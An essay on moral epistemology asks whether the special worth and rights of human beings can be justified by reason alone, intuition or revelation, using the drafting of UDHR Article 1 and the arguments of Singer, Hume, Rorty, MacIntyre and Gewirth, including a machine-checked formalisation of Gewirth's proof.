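# Whether Moral Values and Rights Based on Being Human Can Be Justified by Reason Alone, or Must Rest on Intuition or Revelation

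## What the question asks and what would answer it

Many people believe that every human being has a special worth, and with it rights that no other animal has. Much of law and medicine takes this belief for granted. For example, the law ordinarily treats killing a person as murder but allows people to kill pigs for a living. Philosophers have long disagreed about what could justify the belief. Some look for an argument from premises that any reasoner must accept. Some think that people can see its truth directly, on reflection, without an argument. Others say that human worth comes from God, who has commanded people to respect it or revealed it to them. The dispute falls mostly within moral epistemology, the study of how anyone can know a moral claim or have good reason to believe it. It is also about what, if anything, makes such claims true.

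The claim that it is worse to kill a newborn child than a healthy adult pig shows the difficulty. Most people would accept it at once, and with more confidence than they have in any theory of ethics, but the Australian philosopher Peter Singer rejects the usual reasons for it. In a passage from *Practical Ethics* that appears in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), he points out that a week-old baby is neither rational nor self-conscious and that many animals surpass it in both respects. He concludes that the newborn's life is worth less to the newborn than a pig's life is to the pig. In Progress Pond's *From his FAQ at Princeton University*, he explains that killing a newborn is almost always terrible, but never equivalent to killing a "person", by which he means a being with wants for its own future. Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* also lists newborn infants with animals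 among beings whose moral status is arguably lower than that of the rest of us. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it.

### Asking "why?" until the answers run out

Someone who holds the claim will probably start by saying that the newborn is a human being, and that human beings have a dignity that pigs lack. Asked why humans have this dignity, they might say that humans can reason, make promises and plan their lives. But the newborn can do none of these things, so they have to change their answer and say that she belongs to a kind of being that normally can, or that she will be able to herself in a few years. They then have to explain why the normal abilities of a kind, or the future abilities of an individual, should determine how bad it is to kill her today.

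The classic account of where such questioning leads is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about AD 200. He reports five routes by which earlier sceptics arrived at suspending judgement, and three of them concern the structure of a chain of reasons. The chain may go on for ever, with each reason needing another, so that the argument has no starting point. It may be circular. This happens easily with human dignity, because people who have to defend it often point to how monstrous it would be to treat a baby like a pig, which is roughly the claim they set out to defend. Or the chain may stop at something the speaker simply assumes.

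Sextus is hard on the speaker who stops. If one party may assume a thing without proof, the other may assume the opposite and deserve just as much belief. And if bare assumption can support a conclusion at all, why not assume the conclusion itself and save the trouble? (Some philosophers would take up that invitation, and start with the newborn and the pig.)

The Scottish philosopher David Hume was less troubled by reasons coming to an end. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on the principles of morals, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, and Hume thinks it absurd to want one, since something must be desirable "on its own account". But Hume's chain is made of desires, which do not have to be true, while the belief that it is worse to kill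 the child at least purports to be true.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002), the old problem becomes an argument about moral beliefs in particular. Shortened, it runs:

1. Justification for a moral belief either depends on an inference from other beliefs or does not.
2. Nobody has justification for a moral belief without such an inference.
3. Inferences from premises with no moral content cannot justify a moral belief.
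4. Inferences from moral premises can do so only if the person already has justification for those premises.
5. A chain of inferences that never ends, or that comes back to its own starting point, justifies nothing.
6. So nobody has justification for any moral belief.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of its steps. Intuitionists reject step 2, because they think that some moral beliefs need no inference. Naturalists, who try to derive wrongness from ordinary features of acts, reject step 3. So do philosophers who start from standards of rationality or impartiality, which tell people how to think or choose but which these philosophers consider morally neutral. Sceptics reply that rival accounts of rationality lead to contrary moralities, so the neutrality is doubtful. Contextualists reject step 4, because they think that a belief everyone in a given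 setting shares can serve as a premise there, even without support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an awkward case for them, in which Nazis reason from their shared anti-Semitism. Coherentists reject the part of step 5 about circles, because they think that beliefs can support each other, as in a web. Almost nobody defends the endless chain, which a finite mind could not hold.

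### From "is" to "ought"

Hume gives a well-known early version of step 3 in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He remarks that the moral systems he has read all start with claims about what "is" or "is not", then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and he finds it "altogether inconceivable" how anyone could deduce it from premises so unlike it. Philosophers usually read this as a point about logic, that premises stating only what is the case do not entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

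The newborn belongs to the species *Homo sapiens* and the pig does not, but this does not show which is worse to kill unless we add that killing members of *Homo sapiens* is worse than killing members of other species. A premise like this, which takes an argument from what is the case to what ought to be done, is called a bridging premise. Here it is also the claim the doubter questions. Theological arguments need a bridging premise too, because "God made human beings in his own image" states what is the case and not how people ought to treat whatever bears God's image. Hume had noticed this, and "the being of a God" is the first of his examples of where moralists begin.

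The rule that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" has met apparent counterexamples as a thesis in logic, including those of Arthur Prior in 1960 and John Searle in 1964, and its defenders have restated it to avoid them. Jacob Sparks raises a different objection in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* (2018). Suppose you see that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, and you think that you ought to help. The first thought seems to justify the second, and Sparks argues that it does. The first doesn't entail the second, but most of our evidence doesn't entail what we reasonably believe because of it. Sparks also argues that the inference doesn't need a hidden principle. The obvious candidates tend to be false as they stand (for example, "injurious acts are wrong" would rule out justified punishment), and a demand for a principle behind every inference never ends. He illustrates this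 with Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts the premises of a simple proof about a triangle but refuses the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept that *if* the premises are true then the conclusion is, but the tortoise treats this as one more premise and still refuses the conclusion.

Sparks may well be right about the passer-by. The case of the newborn and the pig seems different, because two people can agree on every fact about both and still disagree about what follows. Sparks's main target, the American philosopher William Frankena, observed that a special rule permitting the step would hardly differ in substance from the missing premise and would need the same defence. A doubter can fairly ask for the rule or the premise, whichever the argument relies on.

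Hume concluded that morality comes from feeling. He says that if you examine a wilful murder, you find motives, passions and thoughts, but no fact that is the vice, until you look into yourself and find disapproval. He also argues that the vice does not lie in relations between things. A young tree that outgrows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the tree. Peter Millican's *Hume's Ethics* (2023) warns against reading this as scepticism, since Hume gives reason a major role in morals. People use reason to work out what their actions will lead to, but on Hume's account they care about the results because of a feeling for "the happiness of mankind", which does not obviously include the happiness of animals such as pigs.

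### Reason alone, intuition and revelation

Justifying a claim by reason alone means arguing for it from premises that any reasoner must accept, without appealing to moral insight or religious authority. An intuition is a state in which a claim seems true on reflection, even though the thinker has not inferred it from other claims. Revelation is what believers think God has made known through scripture, prophets or tradition.

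Matt Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, compares intuitions in this sense with the way things look. A stick half in water seems bent, even to people who know it is straight. Some philosophers hold that when a claim seems true to someone, that person has some justification for believing it, which further evidence can defeat. Others make the stronger claim that certain moral truths are self-evident, meaning that adequately understanding them is enough to justify believing them.

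Reason, intuition and revelation overlap. Richard Price, the eighteenth-century Welsh minister and moralist, treated intuition as a use of the understanding, the same power that grasps necessary truths, and W. D. Ross compared basic duties to the axioms of mathematics. Both would have said that they knew right and wrong by reason, and in a broad sense of "reason" they would have been correct. Their views still fall outside reason alone, because they ultimately answer a doubter by appealing to insight. Religious believers need not choose only one of the three either. Price, like the clergyman Samuel Clarke before him, counted duties towards God among the things the understanding grasps directly. Many believers hold that the same morality can be known through reason and revelation, so a person may learn from scripture what she could have worked out for herself, much as a pupil may learn a theorem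 from a teacher.

A believer who holds that human life is sacred because God has said so can also be asked how anyone knows that God said it, and why people ought to do as God says. The believer may answer with an argument or an intuition, or may offer no further justification.

### What makes a claim true, and how anyone knows it

The question whether human worth must "rest" on revelation can be about what makes a moral claim true, which is its ground, or about how people come to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that a diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. A jeweller can know both facts even though their grounds differ.

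Suppose that God exists and that his will is what makes a newborn's life more precious than a pig's. An atheist could still know that it is more precious, though she would be wrong about why. People knew for thousands of years that fire burns while holding false theories of fire. People might also learn from scripture a moral truth that God did not create and could not have changed. So showing that God is the ground of human worth would not show that people need revelation to know of it, and an atheist's moral knowledge, however secure, is not evidence against a divine ground.

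The dominant method for justifying beliefs in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when calm, reasonably well informed and with nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that fit and explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she keeps adjusting until they agree. In the narrow form, she only makes her initial judgements more coherent. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and she may have to give up any of her judgements.

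The judgement that the newborn has the stronger claim to life conflicts with the principle that killing is worse the more the victim is aware of itself and its future. Singer keeps something like the principle and gives up the judgement. Someone else might keep the judgement and amend the principle to mention species, or the child's future, and would then have to check how the new version handles other cases. Both could reach equilibrium while still disagreeing about the newborn.

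Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium that nobody has shown why a person's initial confidence in a moral belief should make it credible, so the finished system may be no more than coherent fiction. T. M. Scanlon replied, in part, that the method was never a guarantee, and that when two careful people reach different conclusions, they should go back to where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks there is little choice but to appeal to human judgement in some form, since nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. That seems a fair defence of using the method, but it gives the person who prefers the newborn no way to compel Singer to agree.

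A sceptic can attack either side of the distinction. Someone who accepts the regress argument may still think that some moral claims are true, but that nobody is in a position to say which. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie instead attacked the ground of moral claims. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the thesis that there are no objective values. Most philosophers read it as the founding text of error theory, the view that people making moral judgements try to state truths and always fail. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this reading, arguing that he was no kind of moral nihilist.

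Mackie argued that people who make moral judgements commit themselves to demands that bind everyone, whatever anyone wants, but that the world contains no such demands. Prospect's *Ethics is invented not encountered* quotes his claim that they would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". He also argued that cultures disagree about matters such as monogamy because they have different ways of life, which he thought a better explanation than that some have a poorer view of the moral facts. An opponent can deny that ordinary morality involves a commitment to such demands, or accept that it does and deny that the demands are strange. Another argument for error theory, which draws on Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre, bears more directly on revelation. It suggests that moral concepts made sense within a belief in God and are only remnants without it.

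If error theory is right, it is not true that killing the newborn is worse. It is also not true that killing her is morally permissible, because if the theory is right there are no moral permissions or prohibitions.

### Three tests

Short of that conclusion, three questions help in judging any attempt to justify the special worth of human beings.

*Where does the justification stop?* Every attempt to justify moral values or rights either ends at a last reason or goes in a circle, and the reason its defender gives first is often some steps away from that point.

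*Must someone who does not already share the conclusion accept that stopping point?* "Must" here means that the doubter cannot refuse without contradicting himself or giving up something no reasoner can do without. This is Sextus's challenge about assuming the opposite, and a justification by reason alone has to meet it. Someone who appeals to intuition or revelation may fail to meet it and still have good reason for her own belief.

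*Which beings does it cover?* An argument from the ability to reason leaves out newborns, unless someone adds a premise about their future or their kind. An argument from the ability to feel pain includes pigs. The problem is general, because some humans lack the abilities that supposedly set humans apart, while some animals have them to an equal or greater degree. An argument from membership of the human species covers the right beings for someone who thinks a child matters more than a pig, but it needs a premise linking species membership to moral worth, which Singer does not accept.

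## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: agreement on rights without agreement on their source

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. It is probably the best-known expression of the belief that people have rights simply because they are human. Article 1 begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The next sentence adds that they are "endowed with reason and conscience" and should treat each other in "a spirit of brotherhood". The Declaration does not clearly explain why human beings have this dignity. It does not mention God, and it does not explicitly base rights on reason and conscience. The delegates who settled the wording left out an explanation largely on purpose.

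### How Article 1 lost its foundation

The Commission on Human Rights, under Eleanor Roosevelt, had written a draft in which human beings have reason and conscience "by nature". In the autumn of 1948 this draft went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social and humanitarian questions and includes every member state. The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948) lists the amendments that delegations had submitted by 7 October. Brazil wanted the article's second sentence to open with "Created in the image and likeness of God". Belgium wanted to delete "by nature", China wanted to delete "born" as well, and Panama wanted to remove Article 1 entirely.

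According to the United Nations (1948) minutes of the committee's meetings in Paris on 11 and 12 October, the speakers who opposed Brazil's amendment did not attack its theology. Menon of India asked Brazil to withdraw it because some delegations did not share the belief. Grumbach of France respected the religious feeling behind it but thought it useless to seek agreement on human origins. He cited the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who had said that nations should try to agree on a declaration of rights and leave aside the origin of those rights. Grumbach added that this kind of practical agreement had kept France's leaders united during the occupation. Even the Dutch delegate, who favoured the principle and had proposed something similar for the preamble, urged Brazil to give way. De Athayde of Brazil did so, but maintained that most people believed in God and that the Declaration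 ought to refer to this belief.

Santa Cruz of Chile thought that "by nature" should now be deleted too, so that the article would not mention any origin of reason and conscience, whether God or nature. Columbia University's *Article 1*, a history of the drafting, reports that Chang of China also saw the deletion as the best way to avoid theological debate. Many delegates had taken the two words to mean only that reason and conscience are essential to being human, but the committee deleted them by 26 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions.

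Azkoul of Lebanon wanted a foundation for rights more than any other delegate did. He thought Article 1 should state "a universally recognized truth based on reason". He argued that if human beings had reason and conscience by chance, their right to freedom would be accidental too. If society determined what human beings essentially are, their claim to freedom would have to give way to the social order. But if reason and conscience are what distinguish humans from animals, he thought, nothing can alter the right. His proposed text began "Since all human beings are endowed by their nature with reason and conscience", and went on to their freedom, equality and duty to one another.

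Azkoul's argument tries to justify rights by reason alone, but it is incomplete. If having reason gives people rights, it is hard to see why reason acquired by luck should give them weaker ones, since someone who recovers her sight by luck sees as well as anyone else. It also does not follow that reason confers rights because it sets humans apart from animals, since cooking sets them apart too. Azkoul needed a premise connecting reason to rights, perhaps that any being with reason and conscience ought to be free, but he did not supply one.

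He noticed an ambiguity. The French *par la nature* can suggest that some outside power endowed human beings, while *de par leur nature* means "by their own nature", which is what he had meant. The next morning the committee voted 16 to 6, with 8 abstentions, against inserting "by their nature". It then adopted Article 1 as a whole by 26 votes to none, again with 8 abstentions. The United Nations had 58 members at the time, so fewer than half voted for the article.

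Baroody of Saudi Arabia objected to the remaining wording. He said the claim that all human beings have reason and conscience "was not, and had never been, true". He also thought that "dignity" and "rights" meant different things in different countries, and proposed a text in which equality and freedom were "the ultimate human goals". He was right about reason and conscience if the words describe what each individual can do, since a newborn can neither reason nor consult her conscience. Azkoul's phrase would have allowed a reply, because someone can claim that a newborn has a rational nature before she can reason, though whether such a nature matters morally is another question. Deleting "by nature" therefore avoided a dispute about God but made Baroody's objection harder to answer. Kayaly of Syria wanted to keep "reason and conscience" because the words separate human beings from animals.

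Other delegates disliked the word "are". The Venezuelan delegate thought the original wording false, and Iraq proposed that human beings "should be" free and equal, but lost by 24 votes to 16. Earlier in the meeting, Grumbach had answered a Soviet objection to the same sentence by saying that the French revolutionaries of 1789 knew people were unequal and still thought it essential to affirm an inherent right to equality. When Chile moved that people are born "and remain" free and equal, Roosevelt objected that this was obviously untrue. René Cassin of France answered that the committee represented the human community and could proclaim an ideal. The committee rejected the addition, but Cassin's answer also fits the wording it kept, which expresses an "ought" in the form of an "is". The article's second sentence then moves from "are endowed" to "should act" without explanation, much as Hume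 complained that moralists do.

### UNESCO's questionnaire

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had meanwhile sought a foundation for human rights by sending philosophers a questionnaire on their philosophical bases. Jacques Havet (1947), the young French philosopher who ran the project, told Roosevelt in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* that about 150 philosophers had received it and about 70 replies had come in. A committee of experts wrote a report on the replies, which UNESCO hoped would help the delegates agree. In 1949 UNESCO published a selection of the replies with an introduction by Maritain.

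Historians rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, and the American legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon gave it a chapter in *A World Made New* (2001). Some defenders of human rights then cited it as proof that every culture already shared the principles behind the Declaration. The anthropologist Mark Goodale first heard of it in 2005, when a political theorist used it against him in an argument about whether human rights are universal. He later searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston to find out what had really happened, as he recounts in *Letters to the Contrary*.

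The 1949 volume contained 30 replies. Goodale found 22 more, along with letters from people explaining why they had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought that the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits had sent UNESCO a draft of what became the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights*, which was sceptical of universal claims. The 1949 volume did not mention his draft. Two replies that appear in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) were also sceptical. The English critic Herbert Read doubted that rights and freedoms "exist on the universal scale", and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that declarations of natural rights relied on a theory that its critics had destroyed.

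The survey also had little influence on the drafting. In an essay in the same issue of The UNESCO Courier, Goodale writes that most members of the Commission on Human Rights apparently did not know it was taking place. When they considered the report in a closed session in December 1947, some were angry. They voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to send it to member states or use it in their work. Goodale thinks it implausible that the survey demonstrated universality. *The Myth of Universality* (2018) treats the survey's later fame as part of a cultural narrative that people use to find meaning in history.

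Goodale seems clearly right that the survey could not have shown what the world's cultures believe, even if all the replies had agreed. By his count there were only around sixty, from people and institutions that UNESCO had chosen. The delegates' agreement in Paris is better evidence that people with different philosophies can settle on a list of rights. But that agreement was between governments, and the many peoples still under colonial rule had no government of their own to represent them.

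### Agreeing as long as nobody asks why

Maritain, whom Grumbach cited against debating the origin of rights, thought that people who hold opposed theories could agree on a list of rights provided nobody asked them why. "With the 'why,' the dispute begins," he wrote in *Man and the State* (1951). He still thought that people need justifications, because they want to assent only to what is true, even though justifications cannot make them agree. He was also convinced that his own justification was the only one solidly based on truth. It was a version of natural law theory, on which human beings have ends set by their nature and reason can discover how they must act to reach them.

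Maritain's distinction between agreeing on rights and agreeing on their justification is sensible for a committee. Two delegates can vote to ban torture, one because the prisoner bears God's image and the other because torture causes terrible suffering, and their vote makes the prisoner safer without either having to persuade the other. But their agreement is not evidence that either reason is good, and each delegate's reason affects what else she should accept. The delegate who cares about suffering has to explain why a pig should not have similar protection, and the other has to decide which beings bear God's image.

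When the committee debated Article 1 in Paris, the Mexican and Venezuelan delegates preferred "are" to "are born" because they held that human rights begin before birth. Chang wanted to delete "born" so that the question of birth or conception would not arise. The committee kept the word by 20 votes to 12, with 5 abstentions. Kayaly had defended it because it excludes hereditary slavery, a reason unrelated to when rights begin. Delegates could therefore vote for the same sentence while disagreeing about whom it covered. Some of Maritain's critics say that such agreement is merely verbal, because words like "freedom" take their meaning from the theories behind them. That seems too strong for torture or slavery, where people with very different theories can recognise the same violation. It is more plausible for borderline cases, such as newborns and animals.

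### Rorty: stories in place of foundations

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that human rights could do without a foundation. According to Fernandes's *Richard Rorty On Rights*, he argued in his 1993 Oxford Amnesty Lecture that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should put our energy into sentimental education. By this he meant changing people's feelings, above all through stories, so that they count more strangers as "people like us".

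The published version, *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* (Rorty 1998), opens with reports of Serb atrocities against Muslims in Bosnia. Rorty argues that the murderers did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not regard their victims as truly human. He also cites Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves yet found it self-evident that all men have inalienable rights. Jefferson had convinced himself that black people's consciousness, like that of animals, consisted more of sensation than of reflection. A better proof that all human beings have rights would not have changed such people's minds, since they already accepted the conclusion but denied that it applied to their victims.

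Rorty had a philosophical reason as well as a practical one. *Rorty and Human Rights*, a paper from a symposium in his memory, explains that he recognised no morally relevant facts that hold across all cultures, so being human could not by itself ground a right. He still wanted to promote what the Argentine philosopher Eduardo Rabossi called "our human rights culture". A sympathetic 2011 article, also titled *Rorty and human rights*, builds on his view to develop a theory of rights without metaphysics. It treats sympathy and solidarity as conditions of moral progress and calls for "a moral global warming".

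Jefferson's example weakens the claim that reason is useless. He excused owning slaves with a false factual belief about black people's minds, which could be challenged with evidence and argument. Rorty might answer that Jefferson held this belief because he owned slaves, and would have found another excuse without it. That may be true of Jefferson, but an argument can also persuade people who have less to lose by accepting it.

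Another objection is that sympathy tends to fail where people most need rights. Hardly anyone sympathizes with a prisoner who has done something terrible, and a court that protects him has to rely on principles that hold even without sympathy. Rorty could reply that the judges hold those principles because of how they grew up, which is probably true, but they still have to reason about what the principles require.

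Stories can also narrow sympathy. Nationalists tell stories about their enemies, and calling these the wrong stories is a moral claim that someone could ask Rorty to justify. He would decline, saying that he prefers a culture of human rights to its rivals and that no neutral standard could settle the matter. This is consistent, but it gives a person with the opposite preference no reason to change it. And if the aim is to widen sympathy, there is no obvious reason to stop at human beings. Plenty of stories make people care about pigs, which is why defenders of animal rights have an interest in Rorty's approach. Sentimental education might lead people to treat both newborns and pigs better, but it can't show that newborns have a worth that pigs lack.

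### MacIntyre: witches and unicorns

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher who died in 2025, thought that human rights were a fiction unless good reasons supported them. His best-known passage on them comes from a chapter of *After Virtue* (1981), which Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests* reprints with slight changes. He accepts there that law or custom can confer rights on particular groups, but he writes that no rights belong to human beings simply as human beings, and that "belief in them is one with belief in witches and in unicorns".

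MacIntyre first observes that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" in this sense until about 1400. He admits that such rights could still have existed, though nobody could have known of them. His main argument is that every attempt to give good reasons for believing in human rights has failed, just as every attempt to give good reasons for believing in witches has failed. Some eighteenth-century writers called these rights self-evident, but MacIntyre holds that there are no self-evident truths. Some twentieth-century philosophers appealed to intuition, which he takes as a sign that an argument has gone badly wrong. He says that the Declaration, which he dates to 1949, follows the normal UN practice of giving no good reasons for any assertion. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a statement can be true even if nobody can demonstrate it. MacIntyre agrees,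 but replies that the same point could be used to defend belief in unicorns.

The text of Article 1 supports the jibe at the UN, but the jibe is less fair to the people who debated the article. Azkoul did offer a reason, and others voted to leave such matters out because they wanted a declaration that everyone could sign.

The comparison with witches has a weakness. People believed in witches partly to explain events such as sickness, and we now have better explanations. Nobody believes in a right to life in order to explain an event, so the success of other explanations does not count against it in the same way. MacIntyre can reply that he asked for any good reason to believe in rights, and that this difference does not provide one. But if all attempts to provide one have failed, it follows only that nobody has yet justified the belief in human rights, which could still be true. This is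 a more modest conclusion than the one he draws. He also treats self-evidence and intuition very briefly. He writes, "We know that there are no self-evident truths," a large claim for which he gives no argument in this passage.

Other critics say that MacIntyre needs the rights he rejects. In place of rights he offered an ethics of virtues, which people learn within shared practices and traditions. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) argues that his ethics has internal flaws and may need something like human rights to protect vulnerable people. This worry is reasonable because his theory relies heavily on communities, and a community's traditions may not condemn its mistreatment of some members. However, the fact that we would be worse off without rights gives us a reason to want people to believe in them but does not show that they exist.

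Critics also challenged MacIntyre's own foundations, and in *What More Needs to Be Said?* MacIntyre (2008) concedes that *After Virtue* had metaphysical presuppositions he had tried to avoid. He now says that questions about how to act have true answers only because human beings have an end set by their nature. A doubter can ask for good reasons to believe in such an end, just as MacIntyre asked for good reasons to believe in rights. This premise is also very close to the one from which Maritain derived human rights. Maritain and MacIntyre, both Catholic philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, thus began from much the same view of human nature, but Maritain defended the Declaration's rights while MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, called such rights fictions.

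MacIntyre's claim that every attempt has failed depends on his case against each one. In *After Virtue*, he discusses the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive rights from what anyone must accept in order to act at all, without appealing to God, intuition or a natural human purpose.

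## Gewirth's derivation of rights from the nature of action

Alan Gewirth taught philosophy at the University of Chicago and spent about twenty years developing and defending one argument. He thought that anyone who acts must, simply by acting, accept that every agent has rights. An agent is a being that acts voluntarily for its own purposes. His book *Reason and Morality* (1978) is the most explicit modern attempt to justify rights by reason alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he wanted to base morality on action and logic because people can accept or reject intuitions arbitrarily. MacIntyre chose the book as his example of the failed attempts partly because Gewirth held a strict view of reason, which required premises to entail a conclusion and not just provide a "good reason" for it.

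### From a burglary to a universal right

Suppose that Agnes is breaking into Brian's house to steal his silver. (The names come from Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher at Durham and Gewirth's main defender, though his Agnes is not a burglar.) Gewirth's argument, applied to her, runs:

1. Agnes acts voluntarily for a purpose, which is to get the silver.
2. So she regards this purpose as good.
3. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
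4. So she must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So she must claim a right to them.
6. So she must accept that every agent has the same right.

"Good" in the second step means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards Agnes has. She may think burglary is wrong and still want the silver enough to steal it. "Freedom" means she controls what she does by her own unforced choice. "Well-being" has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food, without which she could hardly act. The middle level includes whatever keeps her ability to act from shrinking, such as not being a victim of theft or broken promises. The highest level includes education, income and self-esteem, which help her achieve more.

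Gewirth argues that since the agent regards freedom and well-being as necessary goods, "he logically must also hold that he has rights to these generic features" (those common to all action). If Agnes denied that she had these rights, he argues, she would be accepting that other people may leave her without things she needs. At this point her claim is prudential, meaning that it protects only her own interest in getting things done.

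Agnes's claim becomes a moral one in the sixth step. She might try to keep the right for herself by saying she has it because she is clever. She would then have to say that she would lack the right if she were stupid but still an agent. But a stupid Agnes would need freedom and well-being just as much, and would have to claim a right to them by the same reasoning. Gewirth concludes that being an agent is enough for having the right, and that Brian therefore has it too. The same reply works against any other feature an agent might lack, which seems to include being human. So if Gewirth is right, Agnes cannot claim these rights on the ground that she is human.

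Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency: "Act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" (the people your action affects) as well as your own. Agnes therefore ought not to take the silver. She also has to help others to have freedom and well-being when they cannot manage alone and she can help without a comparable loss to herself. If rights conflict, the one that matters more for successful action comes first, so she should save a drowning child even if it ruins her clothes.

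### What an agent must accept

Gewirth designed his argument to avoid Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is". He argues that Agnes, from her own point of view, has to make a series of judgements, beginning with the judgement that her purpose is worth achieving. The argument thus starts from a value judgement that every agent makes, rather than inferring Agnes's rights from the fact that she is an agent and needs certain things.

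Gewirth calls a judgement "dialectically necessary" if an agent must accept it to avoid contradicting that she is an agent. The clearest example is the principle that you ought either to pursue what is necessary for your end or to give up the end. If someone says he is trying to boil an egg and knows that this takes hot water, but sees no reason at all to heat any, it is hard to believe him. *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* bases the necessity on what it takes to understand that one is an agent. Beyleveld therefore regrets having sometimes written "logically required", since someone can fail to accept such a judgement and still be an agent, though a confused one.

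Strictly speaking, then, the conclusion is that all agents must *hold* that all agents have rights, and it does not follow directly that they have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this unimportant in practice, because a principle that every agent must accept gives every agent as good a reason as there could be to follow it. That seems right as far as justification goes. It leaves the ground of the rights open, however. An error theorist could say that all agents have to make a claim that happens to be false. He would be in an odd position, since he is an agent too and would have to make the claim himself. (David Enoch has raised a different doubt, about why anyone should care whether she counts as an agent.)

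### The machine-checked proof

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, the computer scientists Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) put Gewirth's argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. They added a stronger theorem in April 2019, and the release of 6 February 2026 (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2026) contains both theorems. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) explain that they wanted to show that a computer can handle an ambitious ethical theory without oversimplifying it. They were not trying to defend Gewirth.

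Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first had to build a suitable logic, because standard logic has no symbols for "ought" or "I". For "ought" they used José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional obligation, and for "I" they used David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference depends on who is speaking. In Kaplan's logic a sentence can be true no matter who says it, the usual example being "I am here now". They use this kind of truth to represent dialectical necessity, because Gewirth's judgements should hold from the standpoint of every agent.

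Isabelle/HOL proved that, from every agent's standpoint, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being" is true. It also proved the stronger theorem that, from every agent's standpoint, "Every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being" is true. An ordinary laptop can check the 2019 version in under a second. The researchers also ran Nitpick, a program that looks for situations in which a set of statements are all true. It found one, with a single individual and two possible worlds, so the premises do not contradict each other.

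Gewirth himself had supplied the premises that agents regard their purposes as good, that whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent, and that agents need freedom and well-being for every purpose. To get a valid proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others that he had not stated as premises:

- *Obligation.* If something is possible, and good for an agent more or less by definition, then it ought to be the case. They describe the obligation as instrumental and the premise as the intuitive idea of "seeking the good".
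- *Ability.* If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This strengthens the familiar rule that "ought" implies "can", and it is close to a passage in Gewirth's book.
- *Essence.* Whoever is an agent is essentially an agent.

They also had to define interference. In their system, someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is no longer an open possibility, and a right to something is an obligation that nobody interfere with it.

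The computer check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, although philosophers have accused the argument of hiding a gap. It does not show that the premises are true, and some are hard to accept. For example, it is odd to say that Agnes is essentially an agent, since she was once a newborn who could not act for purposes and may lose that ability before she dies. This difficulty does not arise within the formal system because the system leaves out time.

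The obligation premise matters most, because it takes the argument from what is good for Agnes to what ought to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest premise they could find that was enough for the derivation. The formal version doesn't specify whose purposes the "ought" serves or who has to act on it. Agnes's freedom is good *for Agnes*, but the resulting obligation is simply that she should have it. Someone who doubts that her needs put any obligation on Brian will therefore doubt this premise.

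The premise is also far stronger than its English version suggests. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "given B, A ought to be the case" can hold only if A and B could be true together. Here B is the claim that A is good for the agent by definition. In the formal system, such a claim is true in every situation or in none, so if it could be true, it is true. The premise therefore implies that everything possible is good by definition for everyone, so anything that is possible but not necessary ought to be the case. This includes Agnes's lacking freedom and well-being, which is possible according to another premise. The premises therefore give Agnes a right to be without freedom and well-being as well as a right to have them. The two obligations conflict, but the premises are still consistent because this logic allows such conflicts.

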